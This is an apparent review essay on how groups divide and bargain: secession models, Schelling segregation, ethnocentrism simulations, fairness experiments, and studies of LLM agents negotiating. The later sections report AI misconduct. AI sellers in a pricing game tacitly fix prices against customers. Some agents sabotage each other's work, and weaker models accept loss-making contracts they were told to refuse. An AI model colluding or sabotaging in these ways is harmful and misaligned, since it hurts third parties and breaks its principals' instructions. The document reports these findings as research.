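In a hedonic game, each agent cares only about who else is in its group, and the group has nothing to divide. Jacques Drèze and Joseph Greenberg introduced the idea in 1980. For example, suppose three people are choosing flatmates, all of them dislike living alone, and each flat is too small for three. A would rather live with B than with C, B would rather live with C than with A, and C would rather live with A than with B. If A and B share, C can tempt B away. A can then tempt C away from B, and B can tempt A away from C, so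 A and B end up sharing again.

This cycle depends on one-sided preferences. Anna Bogomolnaia and Matthew Jackson showed in 2002 that a stable division always exists if any two people value each other's company equally and each person judges a group by adding up the value of their companions in it. A move that makes the mover better off by 4 then raises the total value of all companionships by 4. The total can't rise forever, because there are a limited number of ways to divide people into groups. The moves therefore end at a division in which no one wants to change groups on their own, though several people might still want to leave together.

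Suppose four people have political views at positions 1, 2, 8 and 9 on a scale, and each companion is worth 3 minus the distance between their views. The people at 1 and 2 are worth 2 to each other, as are those at 8 and 9, but even the closest members of opposite pairs, at 2 and 8, are worth −3 to each other. Two groups form and stay apart. If a companion is instead worth 8 minus the distance, no pair is worth less than zero to each other, and all four can live together. Their views are the same in both cases, so whether they divide depends on how much they value company relative to how much they dislike disagreement.

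### Countries on a line

*On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) applies this trade-off to borders. In its model, people live at evenly spaced points along a line from 0 to 1. A person's position represents both where they live and what kind of government they want. Every country needs a government, which costs k regardless of the country's population. Residents share this cost equally and vote on where to put the government, which ends up in the middle of the country.

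Radax (2009), in *The number and size of nations revisited*, writes a resident's utility as

g(1 − al) + y − t

where g is the value of a government next door, l is the distance to the actual one, a measures how quickly distance reduces its value, y is private income and t is tax. If there are N equal countries and the total population is 1, each resident pays kN. More countries mean higher taxes but shorter distances.

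The average resident lives at a distance of 1/(4N) from the government, so tax and distance together cost an average of kN + ga/(4N). This is lowest when the number of countries is

N\* = √(ga/4k)

which is the efficient number. A resident on the border lives twice as far away as the average, and bears a cost of kN + ga/(2N). This is lowest at

Ñ = √(ga/2k)

which, rounded down to a whole number, is how many countries the model predicts if people can vote on borders. With more countries than this, borders would be unstable. If one country happened to become slightly larger than its neighbour, people on the border would want to join it, since the lower tax would outweigh the extra distance, and it would keep growing. With fewer countries, voters would approve a new one if there was room for it.

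The equilibrium number is about 41% higher than the efficient number, before rounding. If ga is 100 and k is 1, five countries would be efficient, but people form seven. The cost to residents farthest from their government falls from 15 to about 14.1, while the cost to those living next to it rises from 5 to 7. The average cost rises from 10 to about 10.6.

People separate in this model because they want different governments. They separate too much because everyone in a country pays the same tax, however little they like its government. *The Economics of Political Borders* (Spolaore, 2012) illustrates this with three regions of equal size: North, Center and South. Suppose each resident would pay 30 in tax for a separate government and 10 for a shared one. The shared government would be the kind the Center prefers, which people in the North and South would find as bad as losing 25. They would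 each lose 35 in the union and 30 outside it, so they vote to leave and are each better off by 5. People in the Center then each pay 20 more, so the Center loses more than the North and South together gain.

In general, a region leaves when its dislike of the shared government exceeds two thirds of the cost per head of governing itself. Breaking up is efficient only when that dislike exceeds the full cost. Between these limits, the Center could pay the others to stay. In the example, if each person in the Center paid about 16.7 and each person elsewhere received 8.3, everyone would bear a cost of 26.7, less than the 30 they would pay if they separated.

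Such payments are rare in practice. It is hard to measure how much a region dislikes a government, and the payments might go from poor regions to rich ones. There is also a commitment problem, because the Center can stop paying the North and South once they have joined, and taxes are easier to change than borders. After separatist violence in the German-speaking Italian province of Bolzano in the 1960s, Italy promised the province more autonomy, including over its taxes, in a treaty with Austria. The treaty also sent disputes to the International Court of Justice, so the promise did not depend on Italy alone.

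If the Center resists by force, Spolaore treats secession as a contest. In the example, each person in the North and South has 5 at stake and each person in the Center has 20, but the rebels have twice as many people to pay for weapons. The Center ends up with twice as many weapons as the rebels, who win independence one time in three. So the same differences in preferences that lead to peaceful separation under a vote lead to war when one side can refuse to separate.

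Other circumstances also affect how many countries form. Freer trade makes small countries more viable, because their firms can sell abroad. Rulers who don't need their subjects' consent prefer large countries, where they can collect taxes from more people while paying for only one government. Democratization therefore leads to secessions. Rich regions may leave to avoid supporting poorer ones, even if the two agree about everything else.

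Security is another reason to share a government. In the model in Alesina and Spolaore's *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*, countries break up when international conflict becomes less likely. The number of regional conflicts may then rise because there are more countries to fight each other, though these conflicts are between smaller countries.

The conclusion that voters create too many countries depends heavily on the assumption that people are evenly spread. Radax recalculated the model for uneven populations and found that the conclusion held only when the spread was nearly even. In most of the lopsided cases he examined, voters formed too few countries. In one example, with most people near one end of the line, three countries would be efficient but only two form. People near the border of the crowded country want to join it because its tax is low and its government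 is close. Each newcomer lowers the tax further, and the country in the middle disappears. However, Spolaore cites a study of Japanese municipalities by Hayashi, Nishikawa and Weese that did find too many municipalities. The trade-off between cost and distance therefore seems sounder than any general claim that countries are too small.

### Leaving when the leaver has to fight

In Alesina and Spolaore's original model, a seceding country takes its own people and taxes and is then left alone. *When does universal peace prevail?* (Bloch, Sánchez-Pagés and Soubeyran, 2002) examines secession from a group that shares a prize, where anyone who leaves has to compete with those who remain. Effort determines who wins, as in the basic contest model, and the winners divide the prize equally. An effort of r reduces a person's payoff by r²/2, so each extra unit of effort reduces it by more than the last.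 The table shows what three people can expect if the prize is worth 100 and each chooses their own effort.

| | The one who may leave | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| All three stay together | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| One leaves and the other two stay together | 37.5 | 21.9 |
| All three separate | 22.2 | 22.2 |

A person who leaves does well if the other two stay together. A winning leaver would keep the whole prize, while each of the other two would get only half if they won, which tempts them to free-ride. The pair therefore makes no more effort in total than the leaver does alone, and each side wins half the time. The leaver expects 50 from the prize and spends 12.5 on effort.

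But the other two would then separate, because each can expect 22.2 apart and 21.9 in the pair. A person who foresees this gains nothing by leaving. Bloch and colleagues proved that, for any number of players, if people form groups one after another and foresee what later players will do, they all join a single peaceful group.

Coordinating efforts within each group also discourages leaving, because the pair then fights harder and the leaver gets only about 29. With five or more players, however, leaving is profitable again if all the others stay together.

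Bloch and colleagues also studied groups that compete to set a policy. Suppose three people want policies of 0, 0.5 and 1, and each person's loss is the distance between the policy they want and the one they get. Together they choose 0.5, so each extremist loses 0.5. If one extremist leaves and the others stay together, the leaver's expected loss, including effort, falls only to 0.49. The moderate's loss rises from 0 to 0.37 and the other extremist's from 0.5 to 0.74. If the two who remain also coordinate their efforts, the leaver loses 0.55, more than if they had stayed.

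These results surprised Bloch and colleagues, who had set out to explain why universal peace doesn't prevail. They concluded that strategy alone probably can't explain the conflicts we see, and that an explanation needs something like group identity or ethnic belonging. Their model rules out payments within groups and covers only one person leaving at a time, so a larger faction might still gain by leaving.

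*A Dynamic Theory of Secession* explains conflict without relying on identity. In its model, the group in power can always keep the peace with a small enough minority by offering it an acceptable share of the country's wealth in every period. Conflict followed by secession can occur when a minority's share of the population doesn't match its contribution to that wealth, as it might not in a small region with a large oil field.

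### Sorting that nobody intends

In Schelling's model of neighbourhoods, which he developed around 1970, people move house when too few of their neighbours are like them, and nobody negotiates or votes on who belongs where.

Suppose twelve people live in a ring around a lake, six of type X and six of type O. Each is content if at least two of their four nearest neighbours, two on each side, are of their own type. If the types alternate, everyone has exactly two neighbours of each type, so everyone is content. Two next-door neighbours then happen to exchange houses.

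| | Houses 1 to 12 |
|---|---|
| At first | X O X O X O X O X O X O |
| Houses 6 and 7 exchange by chance | X O X O X X O O X O X O |
| Houses 4 and 9 exchange | X O X X X X O O O O X O |
| Houses 2 and 11 exchange | X X X X X X O O O O O O |

After the chance exchange, the people in houses 4, 6, 7 and 9 each have only one neighbour of their own type. Those in houses 4 and 9 exchange houses, and both are then content. But their exchange takes a similar neighbour away from the O in house 2 and the X in house 11, leaving each with only one. These two exchange houses as well, and the two types now live on opposite sides of the lake. Everybody is content, so nobody moves again. On average, three of a person's four neighbours are now of the same type, although two would have been enough.

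Segregation is not inevitable in this example, because the alternating pattern would have returned if the people in houses 6 and 7 had changed back. But a few ordinary moves can destroy that pattern, and once the types have separated, no one has a reason to start mixing them again. The types separate because people dislike being outnumbered and disregard how their moves affect their neighbours. Romans Pancs and Nicolaas Vriend showed in 2007 that segregation can occur even if everyone likes an evenly mixed neighbourhood best, provided they would rather be in the majority than the minority.

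In Alesina and Spolaore's model, people on either side of a border want different governments. Schelling's residents have the same preferences except for which type they count as their own, and they could all get what they want without separating. A division may therefore come from mild preferences even when it looks like evidence of strongly opposed ones.

### How labels can divide people

The residents in Schelling's model care about type from the start. In evolutionary models, agents can come to favor their own group even when the label that marks it has no other meaning. Experiments suggest that such labels affect both people and language models.

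In *The evolution of ethnocentrism* (2006), Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod simulated agents on a grid. Each agent has one of four colours and plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of its neighbours. Helping a neighbour lowers the helper's chance of reproducing by one percentage point and raises the neighbour's by three. An agent inherits its colour and two rules, which determine whether it helps neighbours of its own colour and whether it helps neighbours of other colours. It can therefore help everyone, nobody, only its own colour or only other colours. Mutations occasionally change an inherited trait, and newcomers with random traits keep arriving.

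In the simulations, about three quarters of the agents ended up helping only their own colour, compared with about a quarter if each of the four strategies had done equally well. Offspring settle next to their parents, so neighbours of the same colour are often relatives who have inherited the same rules. Helping them mostly benefits other helpers. An agent that helps everyone also supports selfish neighbours of other colours, which then spread at its expense.

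An agent's colour is unrelated to what it wants, and agents cannot remember or punish one another. Favouritism spreads because agents reproduce locally and can see colours. Hammond and Axelrod emphasized that favouritism can support a high level of cooperation, but Bausch (2015), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, found that even more cooperation evolves when the model has no groups. He also found that the original results are sensitive to how the model arranges agents in space. Living among relatives is therefore enough to support cooperation, and visible colours mainly restrict it to agents of the same colour.

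Agents in this model refuse to help outsiders but don't attack them. In 2007 Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles published a model in which groups also go to war. Their simulated people inherit a tendency to be either altruistic or selfish towards their own group, and another to be either tolerant or hostile towards outsiders. Tolerant people gain from trade with other groups. Hostile people give up those gains and make war more likely, and those who are also altruistic do the fighting. When one group defeats another, the winners' offspring replace the people killed on the losing side.

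Altruistic fighters do worse than the rest of their group, so they can spread only if their groups do better than others. Suppose two groups have 100 members each, with 60 fighters in one and 20 in the other, and fighters have 10% fewer children. Without war, the share of fighters falls within each group, and the overall share drops from 40% to 37.5% in a generation. But if the group with 60 fighters wins a war and its children take over all the land, the overall share rises to about 57%, even though the share within the winning group fell from 60%.

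Choi and Bowles found that, under conditions they thought likely for early humans, neither altruism nor hostility to outsiders would have survived alone, but the two could have evolved together. Hostility led to wars that rewarded altruism, and altruism made people willing to fight in them. In their model, populations tended to stay for long periods in one of two states, either with many fighters and frequent wars or with few fighters and much trade. The split depends on assuming that groups win or lose as units and that winners replace losers. It doesn't require groups to disagree about anything, although they do compete for the same land. Because the model was fitted to early human societies, it offers little evidence about groups that can't replace each other in this way.

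### Camps that form through trust

Divisions can form much faster when agents learn from each other. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated agents that give yes-or-no opinions on a list of issues and estimate how reliable every other agent is. When two agents meet, one states an opinion, and the other revises both its own opinion and its trust in the speaker.

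A simplified version of the calculation shows how this works. Suppose the listener thinks the speaker's statement is true with probability p, and that the speaker is wrong with probability u. Before hearing it, the listener would expect the speaker to make that statement with probability

p(1 − u) + (1 − p)u

Suppose the listener mostly agrees with the statement (p = 0.8) and has no view about the speaker (u = 0.5). By Bayes' rule, hearing the statement lowers u to 0.2. If p were 0.2 instead, u would rise to 0.8. The listener therefore trusts the speaker more after a statement it agrees with and less after one it disagrees with. In the full model, each agent also tracks how certain it is of each belief, and a surprising statement mainly changes the less certain one.

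Trust then affects opinions. If the listener thinks a statement is 60% likely to be true but hears it from someone it expects to be wrong 80% of the time, its confidence in the statement falls to about 27%. Agents move towards the opinions of those they trust and away from the opinions of those they distrust, which strengthens both the trust and the distrust. Caticha and colleagues ran eight simulations of 400 agents with random initial opinions and levels of trust, and no group labels affecting the result. The agents separated into two camps, whose members agreed with each other and distrusted the other camp.

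The agents in these camps have no conflicting interests and use a learning rule that is optimal for one student learning from one unreliable teacher. Their opinions move apart because they treat a distrusted speaker's statement as evidence for the opposite. A speaker whom the listener expects to be right half the time has no effect on the listener's opinion. In a variant where many agents were inclined to hear agreement in everything others told them, the population reached consensus.

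Caticha and colleagues then gave every agent one of two labels unrelated to the issues. A biased agent perceives more agreement than there is when the speaker shares its label, and less when the speaker doesn't. An agent with negative bias does the reverse. The researchers varied the strength of the bias and the share of agents who had it, and found four collective states.

| Bias | Whom agents tend to trust | Opinions |
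|---|---|---|
| Common and in favor of the other label | Agents with the other label | No consistent camps |
| Very weak or rare | Agents who agree with them | Two camps unrelated to labels |
| Common and in favor of their own label | Agents with their own label | Two camps that match the labels |
| Strong and in favor of their own label, but with many unbiased agents | Agents with their own label | Camps that don't match the labels |

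Opinions and labels don't line up in the last case because the unbiased agents sustain a separate division over the issues. The mismatch lasts rather than giving way to matching camps. In a test where half the agents had a strong bias, the correlation between labels and opinions was only 0.03, and it stayed there after every two agents had interacted an average of a million times in each direction. In a test where every agent had a bias half as strong, the correlation was about 0.60.

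An observer therefore can't tell from the hostility between two camps alone whether labels caused it. A developer also can't predict the outcome by measuring one agent's bias, because the outcome also depends on how many others share that bias. The four states appeared with both short and long lists of issues, but opinions matched labels over a much wider range of conditions with the longer list.

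To check whether AI systems learn this way, Caticha and colleagues tested one language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In 550 trials, they gave it fictional records and the conclusion of an analyst with a known track record. The model's opinion moved in the predicted direction 94.7% of the time. In 712 trials on ordinary topics, such as whether a good education has to be difficult, its trust in another agent moved as predicted 86.0% of the time. These trials support the learning rule for one model answering alone. Whether a population of language models would settle into the same four states remains untested.

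## Whether parties with opposed objectives reach the deals open to them

Most disputes end in a deal. *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993), a study of lawsuits, cites an estimate that 95% of civil disputes settle.

The two sides of a lawsuit want opposite things but often settle, roughly as the bargaining view would lead one to expect. Its critics accept that people often settle, but disagree about why they sometimes fail to. On the bargaining view, parties miss a deal because one of them is hiding something or can't make a believable promise. If so, failures should become rare when an experimenter removes both obstacles. If they remain common, something else is preventing agreement.

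### Dividing lottery tickets

In the late 1970s the economist Alvin Roth and his colleagues tested bargaining theory with a game in which two people divide 100 lottery tickets. A player with 40 tickets has a 40% chance of winning a cash prize, and the two players' prizes may differ. If they don't agree in time, both get nothing. Because each player either wins the prize or wins nothing, a player's utility is the chance of winning, and the experimenters don't have to measure how much the players like money. Nash's solution predicts an even split of the tickets, whatever the prizes are and whatever the players know about them.

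Roth and Michael Malouf found in 1979 that players split the lottery tickets almost evenly when each knew only their own prize. When both knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize tended to get more tickets, which moved agreements towards equal average winnings. In Nash's theory, the prizes make no difference. If the prizes are $20 and $5, an even split gives average winnings of $10 and $2.50, while giving 20 tickets to the player with the $20 prize and 80 to the other gives each an average of $4.

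A follow-up experiment stated the prizes in chips, which the players could exchange for money at different rates. Knowing how many chips the other player could win had no such effect, but knowing their value in money did. Players apparently accepted equal money, but not equal chips, as a reason for an uneven split.

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, had pairs divide lottery tickets that gave one player a chance at $20 and the other a chance at $5, and varied who knew both prizes. The agreements depended mainly on what the player with the smaller prize knew. Some pairs read common instructions stating who knew what, while in others the players learned only that their opponent might or might not know their prize. Pairs with this extra doubt ended without agreement more often, which favors the bargaining view. A likely reason is that a plea for more tickets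 works only if the opponent believes it, and doubt leaves room for bluffing.

Expectations can also prevent a deal when nobody is hiding anything. In *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, Roth and Schoumaker (1982) imagine a man who has always received 80% of the money because, unknown to him, his opponents were working for the experimenter. He and a new opponent each write down a demand, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 100%. Because everyone knows the man's record, the opponent would take a large risk by asking for more than 20%, so the man's expectation is self-fulfilling. But if two people with his history met, each would demand 80% and both would get nothing. Powell thought this kind of failure, caused by incompatible demands, was unimportant. When Roth and Schoumaker manipulated what bargainers expected of each other in an experiment, bargainers with different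 expectations obtained different payoffs.

### Fairness seen from one side

Fearon doubted that two rational people with the same information could hold conflicting estimates of who would win a fight. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues showed that ordinary people easily do so. In their experiments, a motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000 after an accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence, and each knows the other has read them. They have 30 minutes to settle and make sealed offers every five minutes. Each side pays $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a settlement. If they never settle, the motorcyclist receives whatever a real judge awarded after reading the same file.

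Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, ran this experiment with 49 pairs of business students, whose results counted towards their grades. Before bargaining, each student predicted the judge's award, with a reward for accuracy. In the 26 control pairs, the motorcyclist's prediction was on average $21,783 higher than the driver's, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. In the other 23 pairs, each student first listed the weaknesses in their own case. The average gap between their predictions was $4,676, and 4% of the pairs failed to settle.

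Across both groups, the average gap was $6,562 for pairs who settled and $41,800 for pairs who didn't. Even the larger gap needn't have ruled out a deal at the start, because an immediate settlement would have saved each side at least $25,000 in fees, or at least $50,000 together. By the last offer, pairs who never settled had already spent most or all of that money, so little was left to make up for the gap. Some pairs may therefore have missed a workable deal while each side waited for the other to be more reasonable.

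In a 1995 experiment with the same case, Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Colin Camerer varied when people learned which side they were on. 28% of pairs failed to settle when they learned their side before reading the evidence, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of the evidence. Warning people about the bias didn't help, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves.

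More shared information can make a dispute worse. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had people negotiate under the threat of a strike that would be costly for both sides. The more their ideas of a fair outcome favored their own side, the longer the strikes lasted. Background information about the dispute increased this bias, since more information gives each side more facts to choose from. Babcock and Loewenstein also report evidence of biased fairness judgments outside the laboratory, in pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

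These experiments are evidence against the view that bargaining failures disappear once both sides have the same facts. Fearon's argument is less affected, because he set irrational leaders aside and asked only what could make rational ones fight. The students also had little experience and knew nothing of each other's reputations, whereas a real defendant may refuse to settle in order to discourage other claims. Still, Babcock and colleagues note that experienced trial lawyers and union negotiators may show the same bias.

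People also refuse deals because they find them unfair. In the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze studied in 1982, one person proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. A rejection leaves both with nothing. People often reject low offers, even though both sides know the amount and the experimenter enforces the division.

Defenders of the bargaining view can say that such a person wants more than money. Suppose a responder subtracts half of the proposer's lead from their own payoff. An offer of 20 out of 100 is then worth 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −10, so the responder would rather refuse and get nothing. Any offer above 25 is acceptable, which leaves many possible deals, and a proposer who knew this would offer one. Bargaining then fails because the proposer doesn't know how much the responder minds being behind, which is again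 a problem of hidden information. This defence is reasonable, but if researchers can explain every refusal by adding a wish that they measured only through the refusal, no experiment can count against the theory.

### Negotiations between language models

Companies have begun to use LLM agents to bargain with suppliers and customers, and researchers can run thousands of such negotiations under the same rules. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a seller and a buyer negotiate how many units the buyer will order and how much it will pay. Each unit costs 30 to make and retails for 60. Only the buyer knows whether customers will want about 80 units or about 40. The best contract is worth about 2,160 to the two sides combined if demand is high and 960 if it is low, so a buyer with high demand has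 a reason to pretend it is low. The agents exchange messages and offers for up to ten rounds, and get nothing if they fail to agree.

The table shows the results of models bargaining against copies of themselves. The efficiency column gives the share of the possible gain they achieved, ignoring losses from delay.

| Models | Agreement | Efficiency | Average rounds | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
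| Flagship | 100.0% | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Previous generation | 96.8% | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

The agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and achieved 95.4% of the possible gain. Hidden information on one side did little to prevent a deal, but the agents took 2.98 rounds on average, whereas ideally rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. Each agent's instructions stated how much value a round of delay would destroy. After subtracting those losses, the agents kept only 66.2% of the possible gain, compared with 96.4% for rational bargainers. Because a round between programs takes seconds, Liang and Xu treat the 66.2% figure as a stress test rather than an estimate of what a company would lose.

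The high agreement rate is weaker evidence of good bargaining than it looks. Both sides could always gain from some contract, and neither had anyone else to deal with, so an agent that accepted every offer would have reached a deal every time. In 19.2% of their negotiations, the weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side, although they had been instructed to refuse such contracts. These contracts lie outside the bargaining range, so the losing side would have done better to walk away.

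In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) studied agents who sometimes have a reason to walk away, because the buyer and seller each have a secret price limit and the seller's minimum can be higher than the buyer's maximum. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can secure every worthwhile trade under these conditions. In 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, one model opened with an extreme price and then conceded gradually, and it had both the largest share of the gains and the highest rate of deals. A cautious model that conceded quickly got the least as a buyer and completed the fewest deals. Leading models also sometimes accepted prices beyond their own limits and failed to walk away when no worthwhile trade existed.

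The researchers then trained two smaller models to bargain. Learning from examples roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but made deals less frequent. Further training by trial and error made deals more frequent again but reversed part of that increase in share. The reward in that stage did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance, so the models learned to close deals. How often AI agents agree therefore depends partly on what their developers rewarded, and a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that the agents understand their interests.

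Some apparent failures to agree are also measurement errors. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 negotiations per condition with each of two models. In free conversation, one model reached agreement in 93.3% of trials. The other did so in about 97%, after the researchers added agreements that their software had missed. Both reached 100% when they had to use a fixed format for offers. A task with three parties produced no usable results, so these experiments do not show whether agreement is as easy when two agents can combine against a third.

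### Giving way under pressure

Opponents in these negotiations are mostly polite, but Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) studied negotiations with impolite ones in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*. In their conflict tasks, a model and a scripted teammate divide resources that each values differently, and the model's goal is to reach the split with the highest combined value. In the difficult version, the teammate insists on a worse split, tries to make the model feel guilty and threatens to leave.

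The researchers ran the tasks with five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Working alone with full information, the models found the best split every time. With a normal teammate they reached it in 84% of runs, and with the difficult one in only 14%. The models asked about the difficult teammate's needs in 99% of runs, but then accepted its offer in 81%. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed a division of camping supplies worth 39 points, the highest possible. When the teammate threatened to walk away, the model accepted a division worth 37.

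Under pressure, the models still reached deals, which were worth 95% of the best joint total on average. Giving way may have been sensible. If refusing would have led either to the best split or to no deal, insisting on 39 points instead of 37 was worthwhile only if the chance of no deal was below about 5%. Wu and colleagues, however, give half marks to a model that holds firm without reaching the best split and none to one that gives in. People are no better at finding the best split. Only one of the 13 pairs whose real negotiations supplied some of the tasks reached it, though they were bargaining for their own points.

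Over repeated negotiations, an agent known for yielding to threats attracts more of them, and the other side can ask for more each time. Longer reasoning seems to make the models more likely to give in, since Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 90% of runs at its normal setting and 96% when it reasoned at length. Two agents that both give way will agree easily. It is less clear what happens when both press hard, because the difficult teammate in these tasks was always a script.

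### Different rules of fairness

Agents can also hold firm because they think they are being fair. In the earlier two-option game, which pays either 4 and 1 or 2 each, players with different principles of fairness can end up with nothing. In 2021, Stastny and colleagues tested whether learning programs would run into this problem. They trained pairs of programs separately, using different welfare functions (formulas for scoring how good an outcome is for everyone), and then had the programs play each other.

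Separately trained programs usually cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a similar game on a grid, both of which have one obvious way to cooperate. In games with several defensible ways to share the benefits, programs did slightly worse with a new partner than with the one they had trained with if the new partner had the same welfare function, and much worse if it had a different one.

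In one of these games, a disagreement over fairness can turn into a fight. Two players collect coins on a grid. They must arrive together to pick up some coins, which give the highest total but benefit one player more. Other coins belong to one player alone. Under a rule that favors equality, the player who benefits less should take a private coin from time to time. A program trained to maximize the total treats some of these moves as cheating and punishes them, even though both rules are impartial.

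As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues built programs that accept several welfare functions and switch when the other player seems to follow a different one. These programs failed to coordinate only when they had no welfare function in common. But a rigid player can exploit a flexible one. In the two-option game, suppose two flexible players are equally likely to end up at either option, and a rigid player always gets its way with a flexible one. The table gives the first player's average payoff, then the second player's.

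| | Second player flexible | Second player rigid |
|---|---|---|
| First player flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| First player rigid | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each player does best by being rigid if the other is flexible and flexible if the other is rigid, so choosing how open-minded to be is a game of chicken. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each is rigid one time in three, so both are rigid and get nothing one time in nine. A company that programs its negotiator to insist on a respectable principle of fairness may, by doing so, be making a threat without intending to.

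These programs were far simpler than today's language models, and later work seems to address the problem only indirectly. Liang and Xu found that when models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers received on average 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. When flagship models from different developers negotiated with each other, swapping the buyer and seller roles changed the division of the gain by 7 to 18 percentage points. These differences between models could produce incompatible demands, but the models, unlike Stastny's programs, can talk and make concessions. A direct test would give language models different principles of fairness and a reason not to abandon them.

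### Deals at other people's expense

A deal that benefits the parties who make it can harm people outside the negotiation. In Anthropic's pricing game, for example, rival sellers agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Every seller paid 10 for the product, and customers could compare prices. In standard theory, each seller in such a market gains by slightly undercutting the others until the price is close to 10 and profits almost disappear. One agent recognized this in the first round and wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

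Suppose four sellers, each with a cost of 10 per unit, face 100 customers who would each pay up to 20. If all four charge 20, each sells to 25 customers and earns 250. A seller who cuts its price to 19 wins all the customers and earns 900, but only until the others respond. By agreeing not to undercut each other, the sellers together gain 1,000 per round, all of it from the customers. The sellers have opposed objectives but still reach the deal open to them, as the bargaining view predicts. A measure based only on agreements between the sellers would count this as a success.

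The sellers also matched prices without a private channel, so preventing harmful deals may require more than a ban on private messages. The abilities that help rivals avoid a wasteful war can also help them form a cartel.

### When nobody enforces the deal

In most of these experiments, the experimenter carries out whatever the parties agree, and no party can take the money by force or grow stronger during the talks. The results therefore show how well people and AI agents find deals, but they are weak evidence about whether the parties would keep those deals without outside enforcement. Anthropic's sellers are a partial exception, since only the prospect of a price war held them to their agreement. In another Anthropic experiment, agents with incompatible tasks could interfere with each other directly, and they often sabotaged each other's work.

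A few laboratory studies have introduced a commitment problem. In Kai Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017), people bargained with the option of fighting, and they fought more when a coming shift in power made promises unreliable. In an experiment Dustin Tingley reported in 2011, bargaining strength changed over time, and people reached more wasteful outcomes when the game was more likely to continue.

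The earlier two-year example shows why a longer future can make war more likely. A's chance of winning a war falls from 0.8 this year to 0.2 next year. If next year's prize will exist only with probability w, war now is worth 70 + 80w to A, and peace is worth at most 100 + 30w. A attacks if w is above 0.6. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a higher chance of another round supports cooperation, but here a higher chance of a second prize gives the declining side more to lose by waiting. Quek and Tingley's experiments therefore support the bargaining view's account of one cause of war, though students playing for small sums have less at stake than governments and less reason to hate each other.

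Experiments on contests show that people fight wastefully when fighting is their only option. Roman Sheremeta's 2013 survey of about thirty such experiments found that people typically spent far more than the equilibrium amount, with a median excess of 72%. In the basic contest, where two players compete for a prize of 100 and each spends 25 in equilibrium, this would mean spending 43 each and wasting 86 altogether. Critics of the bargaining view can cite these results, but players in such contests usually can't offer each other a deal, so the results don't show that people choose fighting over a settlement.

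An experiment that could settle the dispute would let two parties negotiate over a prize and let either break off and attack, at a cost that leaves room for a deal. The researchers could separately vary whether each side knows the other's costs, whether anyone enforces the deal and whether power is about to shift. They would also vary how opposed the objectives are, by having the two parties value the same goods in some pairs and different goods in others, while keeping the odds of winning and the costs of war fixed.

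The bargaining view predicts almost no attacks when both sides are well informed, deals are binding and power is stable, even if their objectives are completely opposed. If attacks in that condition became more common as objectives became more opposed, that would be evidence against the view. With about 300 pairs in each condition, researchers could usually tell an attack rate of 5% from one of 1%. The parties should also be able to buy weapons before they negotiate, because the contest view predicts that they will waste resources on weapons even when nobody attacks. An experiment with AI agents would need some cases in which fighting leaves an agent better off than any deal on offer. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether an agent makes deals because they are better than fighting or because it has learned to agree to everything.

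## Whether groups divide over objectives or over labels

A religious minority that wants its own schools has both a different objective and a visible label. If its members avoid outsiders, an observer can't tell whether the reason is that outsiders want something different or just that they are outsiders. Most real divisions also involve both, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where groups have labels but no conflicting objectives, or where their objectives change while the labels stay the same.

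### A summer camp in Oklahoma

In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues ran a three-week summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park for 22 boys, most aged eleven. They chose boys who had never met, from settled middle-class families in one city, with similar religious backgrounds and no trouble at school (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1954, *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*). Any quarrel between the groups would then be hard to blame on differences the boys had brought with them.

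In the Robbers Cave experiment, researchers divided boys into two groups, which called themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. At first the groups lived apart, and each developed its own leaders, rules and favorite places. Then the researchers brought them together for a tournament that one group could win only if the other lost. The boys traded insults, burned a flag and raided each other's cabins. When asked who their friends were, the boys named almost only members of their own group. They also overestimated how well their teammates had performed and underestimated how well the other group had.

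Shared meals, a film and fireworks didn't help, because the boys used them to trade more insults. The hostility faded only after a series of tasks that both groups cared about and neither could manage alone. When the camp's water supply failed, for example, they searched for the fault together. The first joint tasks brought only short truces, but as the tasks continued, boys made friends in the other group and dropped most of their unflattering ideas about it.

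The boys were Rattlers and Eagles throughout, so the change in goals can explain why hostility rose and then fell, but the labels alone can't. The labels may still have contributed, since each group wanted to challenge the other as soon as it learned that another group was in the park, before there was any prize to win. Sherif also had no comparison camp where two named groups lived side by side without a tournament.

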